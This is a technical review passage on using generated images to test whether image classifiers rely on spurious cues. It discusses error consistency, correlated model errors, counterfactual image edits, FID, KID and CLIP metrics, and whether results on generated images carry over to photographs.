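In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain that when two classifiers have the same error rate, κ equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if it gave the rest independently. In the last example, the second classifier behaves as if it copied seven out of every eight answers.

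The interpretation fails when the error rates differ. In the hummingbird results of MaungMaung and colleagues, the two standard ResNet-50s had rates of 90.67 and 60 per cent. Even if every image that misled the second also misled the first, κ would be only 0.27. All 75 images misled the robust ResNet-50, so its κ with any classifier misled by fewer is exactly 0, whatever cues the two have learned. For gondola, all four rates were 100 per cent, and κ is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

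Measuring error consistency also requires many images. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 images, and it would be more than twice as wide with 75. When they added confidence intervals to earlier comparisons between vision models and people, many of the reported differences between models were no longer significant.

Selecting the images distorts κ as well. Wiles and colleagues combined their two sets of errors and calculated κ for 30 networks. The ResNet-50 and the ViT that had selected the images had a κ of −0.15, as if they tended to err on different images. But the ResNet had misclassified everything in one set and the ViT everything in the other, so there was no image that both got right. If a and b are the shares of the combined set that each network got right, this forces

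κ = −2ab / (a + b − 2ab),

which is negative for any a and b above zero. The result follows from how the set was built and reveals nothing about whether the two networks rely on the same cues.

The values for networks that were not used in the selection are more informative. Among four vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the pairwise values ranged from 0.47 to 0.65, but between these transformers and a ResNet-50 trained on the standard ImageNet, they were only 0.20 to 0.28. The transformers and the ResNet-50 differ in both architecture and training data, so either could explain the lower values.

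For images that do contain the object, κ also treats all wrong labels alike. It counts two classifiers as consistent if one calls a fly on a flower a bee and the other calls it a daisy. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) therefore adds a measure of whether two classifiers choose the same wrong label on the images that both get wrong. Agreement on "bee" would be better evidence of a shared cue than the mere fact that both are wrong.

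### How independent different models are

Testing more classifiers adds little if their errors are nearly the same. Chegini and Feizi compared 40 models on ImageNet photographs. For each pair of models, they divided the number of images both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. This ratio was typically over 80 per cent for models of the same family and above 40 per cent across all the models. If two models each erred independently on 20 per cent of images, the ratio would be 11 per cent. Generator artefacts cannot explain the overlap, because the images were photographs, but mislabelling could explain some of it.

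*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) finds a similar pattern in 17 models, from eight families, that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' accuracy on individual questions averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By a measure based on all the pairwise correlations, the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones, depending on the set of questions.

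Bugaud also gives a rule of thumb for n models whose errors all have the same correlation ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ).

With ρ = 0.67, four models count as 1.3 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.53 they count as 1.5. Choosing models from different families helps only a little. These correlations may be lower for image classifiers, since *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that correlated errors were more widespread among language models than among image classifiers.

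Different architectures can misclassify the same inputs if they learn from the same data. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), ten kinds of network classified the pixels of hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. Of the pixels that at least one network misclassified, 30 per cent were misclassified by seven or more. In one run, all ten networks misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all of which belonged to two classes. Those classes may be hard to tell from others, so even errors that all the networks share need not come from a spurious cue.

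*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models agreed more often on the same wrong answer, as did models from the same company or with the same architecture. If image classifiers follow this pattern, a group of the most accurate ones would be a particularly weak check on whether a cue misleads classifiers in general.

### Showing one classifier's altered images to another

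In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) alter an image until one classifier's output changes, then run other classifiers on the altered image. This is a more direct way to investigate what the classifiers have in common than looking for correlated errors, which do not reveal it.

The method uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a list of numbers z and turn such a list back into an image. Let D be the part that produces the image, z₀ the list for the original image, and f_b the base classifier, whose output is a probability. The altered list is

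z_λ = z₀ − λ · ∂f_b(D(z₀)) / ∂z.

The program increases λ until the base classifier's output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. For another classifier f₁, Cohen and colleagues then calculate

relative change = [f₁(D(z_λ)) − f₁(D(z₀))] / [f_b(D(z_λ)) − f_b(D(z₀))].

If the base classifier's output falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the second classifier's falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.5. A value near 0 means the edit hardly affected the second classifier, and a negative value means its output moved in the opposite direction from the base classifier's. Both images have passed through the autoencoder, so any flaw the autoencoder adds to every image will largely cancel out.

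The method was tested on a classifier with a known fault, made by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to that of a "smiling" classifier. In the example image, the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 with the original "smiling" classifier and 0.97 with the faulty one, and the eyebrows visibly changed.

They then applied it to bird classifiers trained on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, and paired these with a classifier that recognised water. When the bird classifier had ordinary training, altering a picture to lower its "waterbird" output produced a relative change of 0.35 in the "water" output. Group-aware training reduced this change to 0.25 and raised the AUC for recognising waterbirds from 0.69 to 0.92. Compared with ordinary training, another method meant to reduce reliance on the background raised the relative change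 to 0.42 and lowered the AUC to 0.65.

These experiments compare classifiers for different things, such as birds and water. Cohen and colleagues warn that two such classifiers can appear related only because both rely on the same spurious cue. For example, a cow classifier and a chicken classifier might both give lower outputs when the background is a beach. Such cases complicate their analysis, but they are what a search for shared cues is meant to find.

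To check whether several hummingbird classifiers rely on the same cue, a tester could alter a photograph until one of them, the base classifier, no longer predicts "hummingbird". If the edit removes the feeder but leaves the bird unchanged, and the other classifiers' scores for "hummingbird" also fall, they probably all rely on the feeder. If the edit also changes the bird, the lower scores may be correct. If the other classifiers' scores stay the same, the edit may have exploited a peculiarity of the base classifier, so the tester should repeat the test with each classifier as the base in turn.

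The classifiers should also be trained separately. The face classifiers that Cohen and colleagues tested share every layer except the last, so some of their agreement comes from the shared features.

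## Why looking right is not enough

Testing more classifiers cannot make up for faulty images, and many faults are hard to see. MaungMaung and colleagues describe their generated images as "visually similar" to the reference photographs. But someone who says that a generated picture of a feeder looks right could mean any of four things:

1. It looks natural.
2. It resembles the reference photographs.
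3. It shows the cue and not the class object.
4. Classifiers respond to it as they do to the real cue.

A sharp photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder looks natural and resembles the references, but it can't serve as a cue-only image because it contains the bird. Classifiers may label a clumsy, unnatural-looking painting of an empty feeder "hummingbird" as often as they do a photograph of one.

### Quality scores and naturalness ratings

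MaungMaung and colleagues measured picture quality with TOPIQ, a no-reference score, meaning it doesn't compare the picture with an original. Such scores usually come from a model trained to predict how people would rate a picture. The last column of the table is the average over their four classifiers.

| Class | TOPIQ, six reference photographs | TOPIQ, 75 generated images | Spurious accuracy of generated images, per cent |
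|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 0.62 | 0.60 | 87.2 |
| Freight car | 0.65 | 0.49 | 97.7 |
| Fireboat | 0.55 | 0.37 | 82.3 |
| Gondola | 0.69 | 0.45 | 100.0 |
| Flagpole | 0.63 | 0.47 | 99.0 |
| Koala | 0.66 | 0.56 | 63.3 |

The generated gondola images scored far below the photographs for quality, although all 75 misled every classifier. The koala images had the second-highest quality of the generated sets and misled the classifiers least often. Across the six classes, the rank correlation between quality and spurious accuracy is −0.31. Six classes are too few to rule out a relationship, but there is no sign that better-looking images are more misleading. A quality score also doesn't measure what the picture shows, so it could be the same for a canal with a gondola and a canal without one.

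Ten people also rated images for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. For each class they saw ten images, some real and some generated. The real images received the top score 46.33 per cent of the time and the generated ones 20 per cent. The paper calls these percentages of users, but 46.33 per cent of ten users is not a whole number. It does equal 139 out of 300 ratings, which fits ten people rating five real and five generated images in each of six classes. More than half of the ratings for real images were below the top score, so even a real picture of an isolated cue can look a little odd.

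### The same cue in a new scene or colour

When the new scene was clearly visible, the generated flower misled at most one of the four classifiers. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that this was a side effect of fine-tuning the text encoder. The flower may have become smaller or less red when the scene changed. If the loss of the close-up style was the cause instead, "red flower" is an incomplete description of the cue. Cropping the new images around the flower and testing them again would help distinguish the two explanations.

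They also tried a few single pictures to find out what makes the flower misleading.

| Picture | Labelled "hummingbird" |
|---|---|
| Red flower | Yes |
| The same flower in another colour | No |
| Red bird feeder | Yes |
| Backpack in the style of the red flower | No |

A person asked only whether the recoloured picture still shows a flower would say yes. Colour evidently mattered for this picture. MaungMaung and colleagues conclude from the backpack that shape and style matter too, but the red pattern may have raised the "hummingbird" score without raising it above the score for the correct label. This is possible because "backpack" is an ImageNet class, whereas most flowers have no class of their own. Comparing the "hummingbird" score before and after the change of style would show whether it rose.

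### Distances between sets of images

To measure how closely generated images resemble real ones, researchers most often use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass both sets through Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and record 2,048 features for each image. They then compare the averages μ and the covariance matrices Σ, which describe how the features vary together:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ ).

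The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature of standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)². A lower value means a closer match.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares pairs of images instead:

KID = mean k(r, r′) + mean k(g, g′) − 2 · mean k(r, g),

where k measures how similar the features of two images are. As *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) explains, KID does not need FID's assumption that the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

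Both distances describe whole sets, so they can hide a fault in individual images. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is one feature, equal to 1 if a picture contains a bird and 0 if it does not. No real feeder photograph contains a bird, but a share p of the generated ones do. The generated set then has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so

FID = p² + p(1 − p) = p.

If one picture in a hundred contains a bird, the distance is 0.01. A real bird would affect many of the 2,048 features, but so would a slight difference in lighting across the whole set. The total does not show whether birds or lighting caused it, let alone which pictures contain a bird.

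Wiles and colleagues compared their two sets of misclassified images with ImageNet's test photographs. They also included ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult photographs their captions came from, as a reference.

| Set | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training photographs | 2.3 | 0.0003 |
| Generated images that the ResNet-50 misclassified | 48.3 | 0.0305 |
| Generated images that the ViT misclassified | 53.9 | 0.0330 |
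| ImageNet-A | 56.6 | 0.0460 |

By both measures, the generated images are closer to ImageNet than ImageNet-A is. But ImageNet-A contains only real photographs, so its higher FID cannot mean that it looks less natural. Part of the distance may come from ImageNet-A covering only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The lower FID also does not indicate which cue caused an error. The misclassified images could include a fly on a flower, a fly too small to see clearly, and a lemon drawn in place of a saltshaker. To link an error to the flower, Wiles and colleagues needed a different experiment, so they generated images of flies with and without flowers.

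A low FID can be a bad sign for cue-only images. Generated images of bare feeders should have a fairly high FID when compared with ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, because the birds are missing. Adding birds would probably lower the FID, but the images would no longer isolate the cue. Photographs of bare feeders would be a better comparison, but Spurious ImageNet has only 75 photographs per class, far too few to estimate how FID's 2,048 features vary together.

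An FID score also depends on the network that supplies the features. In *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026), FID ranked X-ray generators differently with Inception features than with features from a network trained on medical images, with a rank correlation of 0.447. Inception is also a poor fit here because it learned from the same photographs as the classifiers under test, so it may itself associate feeders with hummingbirds.

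### Automatic checks of what an image shows

CLIP similarity applies to one image at a time. CLIP converts the picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, E, and the score is the cosine between them:

similarity = cos( E(image), E(caption) ).

This comes closer to checking for the cue and the object, and Vendrow and colleagues used it to filter out failed images. But CLIP has spurious associations too. In the searches with DiG-IN, CLIP labelled a waffle "waffle iron". A filter that uses CLIP to check for a waffle iron might therefore keep an image of a plate of waffles.

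The numbers in this example are invented. A tester asks a generator for 1,000 pictures of a hummingbird at a feeder and 1,000 of a hummingbird without one, and it leaves out the bird in 100 of each. CLIP, used as a filter, keeps 90 per cent of the pictures that show the bird. Where the bird is missing, it keeps 60 per cent of the pictures with a feeder but only 5 per cent of those without. The filtered feeder set then has 810 pictures with a bird and 60 without, so 6.9 per cent are mislabelled. In the other set, 5 of 815 are mislabelled, or 0.6 per cent. If a classifier called the 60 pictures of a feeder with no bird "hummingbird", those answers would be marked correct, and its reliance on the feeder would raise its measured accuracy.

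For cue-only images, the same association has the opposite effect. The tester would discard pictures that CLIP scores as similar to "a photo of a hummingbird", which could include the most convincing pictures of empty feeders. Discarding those would make the classifier seem less reliant on the cue. A picture of a feeder with a small bird behind it may still match "a photo of a bird feeder" well enough to pass.

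Stable Diffusion also uses a CLIP text encoder to encode its prompts, so the generator and the filter may make the same errors about what words mean. If both match "walking stick" to canes when the class is the insect, pictures of canes will pass the filter. Filtering improved Vendrow and colleagues' images on average, but the remaining errors may still be related to the cue.

Another kind of automatic check uses an autoencoder, which reconstructs unfamiliar pictures less accurately, so a large error suggests that the picture does not belong with the training images. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared two such checks with the judgements of 220 people. They define a valid image as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task, and they distinguish this from realism. A digitally altered dog can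 look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as a dog.

Four of the test generators could make ImageNet-style pictures, and all of those pictures passed both checks. For one of these generators, Sinvad, the two people who judged each picture agreed on only 10 of 20, and they considered only 6 of those valid. Riccio and Tonella explain that the autoencoders had learned such a wide range of small details that they could reconstruct almost anything, including incoherent patchworks.

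With house numbers, the checks instead rejected too many images. One generator produced black-and-white digits, and the checks rejected at least 99 of its 100 images, although people judged 61 per cent of the images they agreed on to be valid.

Even a valid picture can have the wrong label. Sinvad altered pictures of house numbers that showed a 5 until the classifier gave another answer. People considered 90 per cent of the results valid, but only 9 per cent of the valid ones still showed a 5, so the classifier was right not to answer "5" for the rest.

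### Whether the scores predict a useful test

Most studies of these scores examine whether the images are good for training. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, examined whether generated images are good for testing. They ran 24 face-recognition models on 12 sets of generated faces and seven standard sets of photographs, and compared the model rankings from each set. They calculated FID with features from a face-recognition network instead of Inception. Five of the 12 sets show the pattern.

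| Generated set | FID, range over five sets of photographs | Average rank correlation with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | 26.1 to 57.9 | 0.65 |
| MorphFace | 31.6 to 64.2 | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | 51.9 to 92.0 | 0.87 |
| SynFace | 125.4 to 196.6 | 0.61 |
| ControlFace10k | 230.0 to 351.5 | −0.52 |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that a low FID is "necessary but not sufficient" for a good test set. The CemiFace results support the claim that it is not sufficient, since CemiFace's images were closest to the photographs but ranked the models much less accurately than those from MorphFace and Vec2Face. It is less clear that a low FID is necessary, because SynFace did almost as well as CemiFace with an average FID more than four times as high.

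The order of all 12 sets by average FID has a correlation of about 0.67 with their order by how well they ranked the models. Among the seven sets with the lowest FID, the correlation is only about 0.35. FID is therefore more useful for spotting very poor sets than for choosing among good ones. ControlFace10k, a set designed for evaluation, was the worst of the 12.

A set of generated images that ranks models correctly may still be unable to isolate a cue. No study appears to have tested whether FID, CLIP similarity or a quality score can predict whether a set isolates a cue.

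Studies disagree on whether generators with better FID produce more useful training images. In *CheXGenBench* (2025), chest X-ray generators with a better FID rank tended to, with correlations of 0.77 for classification and 0.78 for outlining structures. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026), Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues found exceptions among generators trained on very few images. When they added noise to the training of one generator of handwritten digits, its FID worsened from 50 to between 62 and 92, but classifiers trained on its images improved from about 40 to 50 per cent accuracy on real digits. For retinal scans, classifiers trained on images from even the generator with the lowest FID did little better than guessing.

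*Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity measures on 21 variants of training datasets and found that none was consistently best. Measures of appearance worked better when the images differed in texture or lighting, and measures that match corresponding points worked better when pose or viewpoint varied.

Similarly, experts' judgement that images look real does not show that the images are useful. In *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection*, Baldini, Kushibar and colleagues (2025) showed five throat specialists ten real and ten generated images. The specialists' average AUC for telling them apart was 0.507, where 0.5 is guessing, although the reported accuracy of 67 per cent is harder to reconcile with guessing. To test whether the images were useful, the researchers trained lesion detectors on them.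 Adding a random selection raised average precision, a standard measure of detection, from 0.359 to 0.519 on images from another hospital. Adding the images on which three earlier detectors' confidence varied most raised it to 0.580. Both selections came from the same generator, so its general realism cannot explain the difference.

The success of generated images as training data is only indirect evidence that they are suitable for testing. A few wrong labels may do little harm among thousands of training images, but in a test for a rare error they can outnumber the classifier's real failures.

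### Appearance as a first filter

Rejecting images that look badly wrong still makes sense. An incoherent patchwork has no correct label, and a classifier's answer to it reveals little about how it handles photographs. Wiles and colleagues found that even a prompt for "a realistic photograph" sometimes produced something else, as with a ladybird in a plastic bag. Inspection is quick, and better generators leave fewer images to reject. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) reports that on complex datasets diffusion models produced up to 80 per cent more valid test images with the intended label than simpler generators did.

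MaungMaung and colleagues suggest generating many images with different noise and guidance scales to get satisfactory ones. If a tester then keeps only the best-looking images, the spurious accuracy on those images may differ from the rate for all the images generated. A tester who judges naturalness strictly may also reject unusual combinations of cue and setting, which are often the ones needed for the test. The person who rejects images should not know how the classifier labelled them, and should apply the same standard to the images without the cue.

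Some faults in generated images will pass any visual inspection. The empty plates that Stable Diffusion generated looked natural. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that a network can easily separate real from generated images that people find hard to tell apart.

### Checks after visual inspection

For each image, people should label separately whether the cue is visible and whether the class object appears anywhere, including in the background. For the red flower, they should also record its colour and whether it is shown in close-up, since both may affect the prediction.

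Riccio and Tonella had two people judge each image, added an easy question to catch inattentive workers, and discarded images on which the two disagreed. For images of house numbers, the pairs agreed only 68 to 76 per cent of the time. With so much disagreement, a tester should report how many images were discarded and how much the result would change if they were included.

For a very large set, people can label a random sample. If they find no class object in n sampled images, the share of the full set that contains one is below roughly 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is 4 per cent for a sample of 75 images and 1 per cent for 300.

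For the red flower, the generated controls without the cue could be the same flower in other colours and red objects of other shapes, each in close-up and in a wider scene. Running the recolouring test on a hundred pictures of each kind instead of one would show how much colour matters and whether its effect depends on the scene. People should label the controls too, because the generator may add the cue even when the prompt doesn't include it.

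The remaining check is to search the generated images for near-copies of the reference photographs. If 75 images only repeat six photographs, they count as six independent images, and the margin of error at a spurious accuracy of 60 per cent is about 39 percentage points instead of 11.

FID does not detect copying. A generator that reproduced the reference images exactly would have an FID of zero against them. *DPImageBench* (2025) lists among FID's limitations that it does not penalise memorised images. In *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric* (2025), the generated retinal images with the lowest FID were less helpful for training, probably because the generator had memorised some of its small training set.

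Arroyo Galende and colleagues used a more direct check that would suit cue-only images. For each image x, calculate the distance to the nearest reference r,

d(x) = minᵣ ‖φ(x) − φ(r)‖,

where φ is a list of image features. Do this for the 75 generated hummingbird images and for the 69 hummingbird photographs in Spurious ImageNet that were not used as references. If 60 per cent of the generated images but only 5 per cent of the photographs lie within a certain distance of a reference, the generator is probably copying. The tester should also compare the generated images with one another, count each group of near-copies once, and recalculate the spurious accuracy.

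## Whether results on generated images hold for photographs

A generated test set can pass all of these checks and still mislead, because most classifiers are meant for photographs. A tester who applies a result to photographs may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last:

1. The same failure occurs in photographs.
2. Classifiers rank the same way, so the ones that the cue misleads most often on generated images are also the ones it misleads most often on photographs.
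3. The rates are equal.

Suppose, as an invented example, that feeders mislead one classifier on 60 per cent of generated images and another on 30 per cent, but on only 6 and 3 per cent of photographs. The generated images would correctly show that feeders mislead both classifiers and which one they mislead more often, but both rates would be ten times too high.

### Finding the same failure in photographs

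Wiles and colleagues ran the fly tests described earlier on images from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They also tested crayfish in nets with both generators, and tested flies and crayfish on photographs from Google's image search. They used 30 images of each kind from each source and kept only photographs that showed the right animal. The table gives the number of errors out of 30, without and with the cue. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the cue had no effect (two-sided Fisher test).

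| Source | Flies labelled "bee" | p | Crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 0, then 9 | 0.002 | 0, then 4 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion | 1, then 2 | 1.0 | 4, then 16 | 0.002 |
| Web photographs | 0, then 2 | 0.49 | 0, then 4 | 0.11 |

(The Stable Diffusion counts may include other wrong labels, since the paper calls them only "failures".)

If flowers made no difference, the two "bee" errors would be equally likely to fall on any of the 60 photographs. The chance that both would fall among the 30 with a flower is 30/60 · 29/59 = 0.246. Including the chance that both would fall among the 30 without a flower doubles this, giving a p-value of 0.49. The same calculation for four errors gives 0.11.

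Wiles and colleagues conclude that the failures extend to real photographs, but neither result is significant at the usual level of 0.05. With 30 photographs of each kind and no errors on the plain ones, a result would need six errors on the photographs with the cue to be significant. The two results are stronger evidence together, because if neither the flower nor the net affected the classifier, the chance that all six errors across both tests would fall on photographs with the cue is only 1.4 per cent, or 2.8 per cent in a two-sided test.

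The test was also too small to reliably detect even a fairly common failure. Suppose the classifier labels 13 per cent of photographed crayfish in nets "chainlink fence" and never makes that error when there is no net. A test with 30 photographs of each kind would then find a significant difference only one time in five.

A larger check covered 36 further confusions, with about 100 web photographs for each description and five ResNet-50s trained from different random starting points. The rate of the chosen error rose in six cases, including these four:

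| Confusion, and what the description added | Generated images, per cent | Photographs, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Robin as hummingbird (flying) | 0.0032 to 7.35 | 1.10 to 10.31 |
| Chameleon as agama, another lizard (on a stick, orange and white) | 0.15 to 1.01 | 1.70 to 4.35 |
| Lighthouse as submarine (on a small island at the horizon) | 0.041 to 12.5 | 0.38 to 2.68 |
| Lighter as candle (with a flame) | 5.37 to 41.67 | 0.65 to 2.63 |

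Only the robin result is clear on its own. The other three amount to two or three more errors per network. Testing five networks does not enlarge the sample, because all five classified the same photographs.

The robin example also shows why the size of an increase may differ between generated images and photographs. Adding "flying" multiplied the error rate by more than 2,000 on generated images but by only nine on photographs. The error rates for flying robins were similar, but the baseline rate was much higher on photographs, presumably because a search for "robin" already returns some birds in flight.

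In the other 30 cases, no network made the chosen error on any photograph. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs. This is plausible for most of these cases, since a network with an error rate of up to 3 per cent could still make no errors on 100 photographs. But it does not explain the largest effects, such as the classifier labelling 75 per cent of generated white envelopes with a red dot "ping-pong ball" and 42 per cent of generated fluffy white feather boas "maltese dog". Either the searches returned few photographs of such objects, or these failures occur mostly on generated images.

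The training photographs provide another kind of evidence. For each of three generated images that a vision transformer got wrong, Wiles and colleagues looked up the ten ImageNet photographs with the most similar features. One image showed a mushroom with a human hand, which the transformer labelled "snail". All ten photographs were of snails, with similar hands and grass, whereas the ten most similar photographs of mushrooms had neither. The snails themselves are weak evidence, because the features came from the transformer that made the error. The hands are more informative, because they suggest that the network had learned from photographers' habit of including hands in pictures of snails.

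The plates that Vendrow and colleagues photographed and the images that Augustin and colleagues found in LAION likewise confirm failures without measuring their rates.

### Why the rates differ

Even without an added cue, the ResNet-50 made far fewer errors on generated images of flies, crayfish and Persian cats than on ImageNet's test photographs of them.

| Class | Errors on photographs, per cent | Errors on generated images, per cent | Ratio |
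|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 8 | 0.48 | 17 |
| Crayfish | 18 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Persian cat | 16 | 0.11 | 145 |

With 50 test photographs per class, 8 per cent is only four photographs of flies, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (2 to 19 per cent) still excludes 0.48. The ratios vary too much between classes for a single correction factor to work.

The results for flies on flowers suggest the same. The classifier labelled 0.72 per cent of the generated images "bee". If the rate were the same for photographs, two or more such errors in 30 would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so this confusion is probably more common in photographs.

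Error rates also vary between generators. The ResNet-50 misclassified 12 of 30 plain flies from DALL·E 2, compared with an error rate of 0.48 per cent on images from Imagen, although part of the gap may come from a stricter way of counting errors. If two generators give different error rates for the same classifier, at least one of those rates must differ from the rate on photographs.

### A lower limit on the true error

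Even if the rates differ, a generated test might establish a minimum for the true error rate. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, derive such a limit for a tester who has a generator and a few labelled real examples. They divide all possible inputs into areas, for instance by assigning each input to the nearest real example. With probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂,

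true error ≥ ( √(F − ε − B + D) − √D )²,

B = √( ½ · ln(1/δ₂) · Σᵢ (gᵢ/g)² ),

D = (a/g) · ln(1/δ₁).

F is the error rate on the generated examples. ε is the average difference in score between generated and real examples in the same area, where a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0. There are g generated examples, gᵢ of them in area i, and a is the highest true error rate in any area. B and D allow for chance. The formula applies only if F is at least ε + B.

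Suppose F is 20 per cent, ε is 5 points, and there are 50,000 generated examples spread evenly over 500 areas. With δ₁ = 0.01, δ₂ = 0.2 and a = 1, B is 4 points and the true error is at least 10.4 per cent. With 75 real examples and therefore 75 areas, B rises to 10 points and the lower limit on the true error falls to 4.2 per cent.

The proof assumes that the real examples are a random sample and that generated examples fall into each area as often as real ones do. A generator that draws too many blue crayfish, for example, breaks the second assumption. Because the share of real examples in each area is unknown, Hoang Thanh and colleagues estimate it from the generator's output.

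For spurious cues, the formula has a more basic limitation. A generated example with score u, in the area of a real example with score s, contributes

u − |u − s|,

which can never exceed s. If the classifier gets the real example right, an error on a generated neighbour contributes 1 − |1 − 0| = 0. The limit therefore cannot exceed the error rate on the real examples, reweighted by area. If the classifier labels every real photograph correctly, the method cannot prove any failure, however many generated feeders fool the classifier.

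The experiments used simulated data and tables of bank customers, loan applicants and incomes, but no images. On the three tables, the calculated limit was below the true error for all eight classifiers, by at most 4.5 percentage points. The raw error on generated data was much less reliable. For a neural network on the bank data, the raw error was 18.5 per cent, the true error was 10.5 per cent and the calculated limit was 7.8 per cent. The generator had an advantage because Hoang Thanh and colleagues trained it on the same records from which they computed the true error.

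With another generator, trained on a much smaller set, the raw error on the output rose from 14.5 to 35.5 per cent. The limit hardly changed (9.2 and 9.3 per cent), as one would expect if it depends mainly on the real examples.

### Networks can tell generated images from photographs

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* describes a test in which four recent generators recreated ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A model captioned each photograph, and the generators used the captions as prompts, so the generated images should have similar contents to the photographs. A network still separated the two sets almost perfectly.

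Blurring generated images may not remove the traces that identify their generator. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a network that identifies which of four generators made an image was still 100 per cent accurate after heavy blurring. Even if a network could not tell generated images from photographs, that would not prove the two equivalent, as *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) acknowledges.

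Separability makes an extreme failure possible. Suppose a network D can tell the two kinds of image apart. One can then define a classifier that gives the correct label when D reports a generated image and the opposite label when D reports a photograph. If D is wrong on a share a of the generated images and a share b of the photographs, the classifier's error rates are

a on generated images, and 1 − b on photographs.

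The researchers trained a network on generated images with correct labels and on photographs with swapped labels. Its error rate was about 0.5 per cent on generated images and 99.25 per cent on photographs. No test on generated images could have revealed the failure on photographs. Their proof also shows that a network can fail this way even when the two sets of images are close, at least as measured by the Wasserstein distance, the kind of measure on which FID is based.

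Ordinary training gave a much better result. The same researchers trained 90 networks from 14 families on generated images only. Networks that made more errors on generated test images also made more on photographs. For one generator, the error rate on generated images accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the error rate on photographs.

Both results can be true. The swapped-label network shows that a classifier can reverse its answers on photographs, but ordinary training never rewards this, and the 90 networks show what training usually produces. Features that distinguish a bear from a big cat in generated images, such as the shape of the head, also distinguish them in photographs.

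The paper expresses part of this idea as a theorem about smooth classifiers. Let f(x) be the classifier's score, whose sign gives the label, and f*(x) the score of an ideal classifier. Let L and L* be the fastest rates at which the two scores can change as the image changes. If the classifier is right about a generated image x, it agrees with the ideal one on every image closer to x than

r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L, |f*(x)| / L* ).

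A score of 4 that can change by at most 2 per unit of distance cannot change sign within 2 units. On photographs, the classifier's error rate can exceed the ideal classifier's by at most the share of photographs outside all such neighbourhoods around the generated images. This limit does not constrain the swapped-label network, because its answer changes abruptly between a generated image and a similar photograph. The paper checks the theorem only on points in a plane, so how much it guarantees for real images is unknown.

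The correlation across the 90 networks is only indirect evidence for the tests in the earlier sections, because those networks learned from generated images, whereas most classifiers under test learned from photographs. General skill could also explain much of the correlation, since a network that recognises bears poorly will do so in both kinds of picture. Two equally skilled networks might still rank differently by how far they rely on a cue.

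The correlation also does not hold when the generator changes. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports results for a ResNet-50 trained on images from each of 13 generators and tested on more images from the same generator and on photographs.

| Source of training images | Accuracy on its own images, per cent | Accuracy on photographs, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6 | 45.5 |
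| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 92.6 | 39.4 |
| FLUX-dev | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| Qwen | 97.9 | 9.9 |

Across all 13, the rank correlation between the two accuracies is −0.77. Scores on generated images can therefore be useful for comparing classifiers tested on the same set, but misleading when each classifier has its own generator.

Testing a repair only on generated images carries a similar risk. Wiles and colleagues retrained a vision transformer with generated failures making up 5 per cent of each training batch. Its accuracy on held-out generated failures rose from 5.6 to 88.1 per cent, while its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell slightly, from 82.6 to 82.1 per cent. The network may have stopped relying on the misleading cues, or it may have learned separate rules for images that look generated. Telling which would require testing it on photographs that contain those cues.

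### Comparing model rankings in SpuriVerse

SpuriVerse, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, allows a direct comparison of rankings. For each of its 124 cues, it contains one photograph, ten generated images, and one multiple-choice question that applies to all 11.

The photographs came from existing benchmarks with 55,911 questions, of which GPT-4o answered 11,225 wrongly. GPT-4o then judged whether a spurious cue could explain each error, which left 1,717 questions, and two people reduced these to 194. Of those, the final 124 passed the test on generated pictures described in the first section, which required a fall of at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

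| Accuracy, per cent | Photographs with the cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
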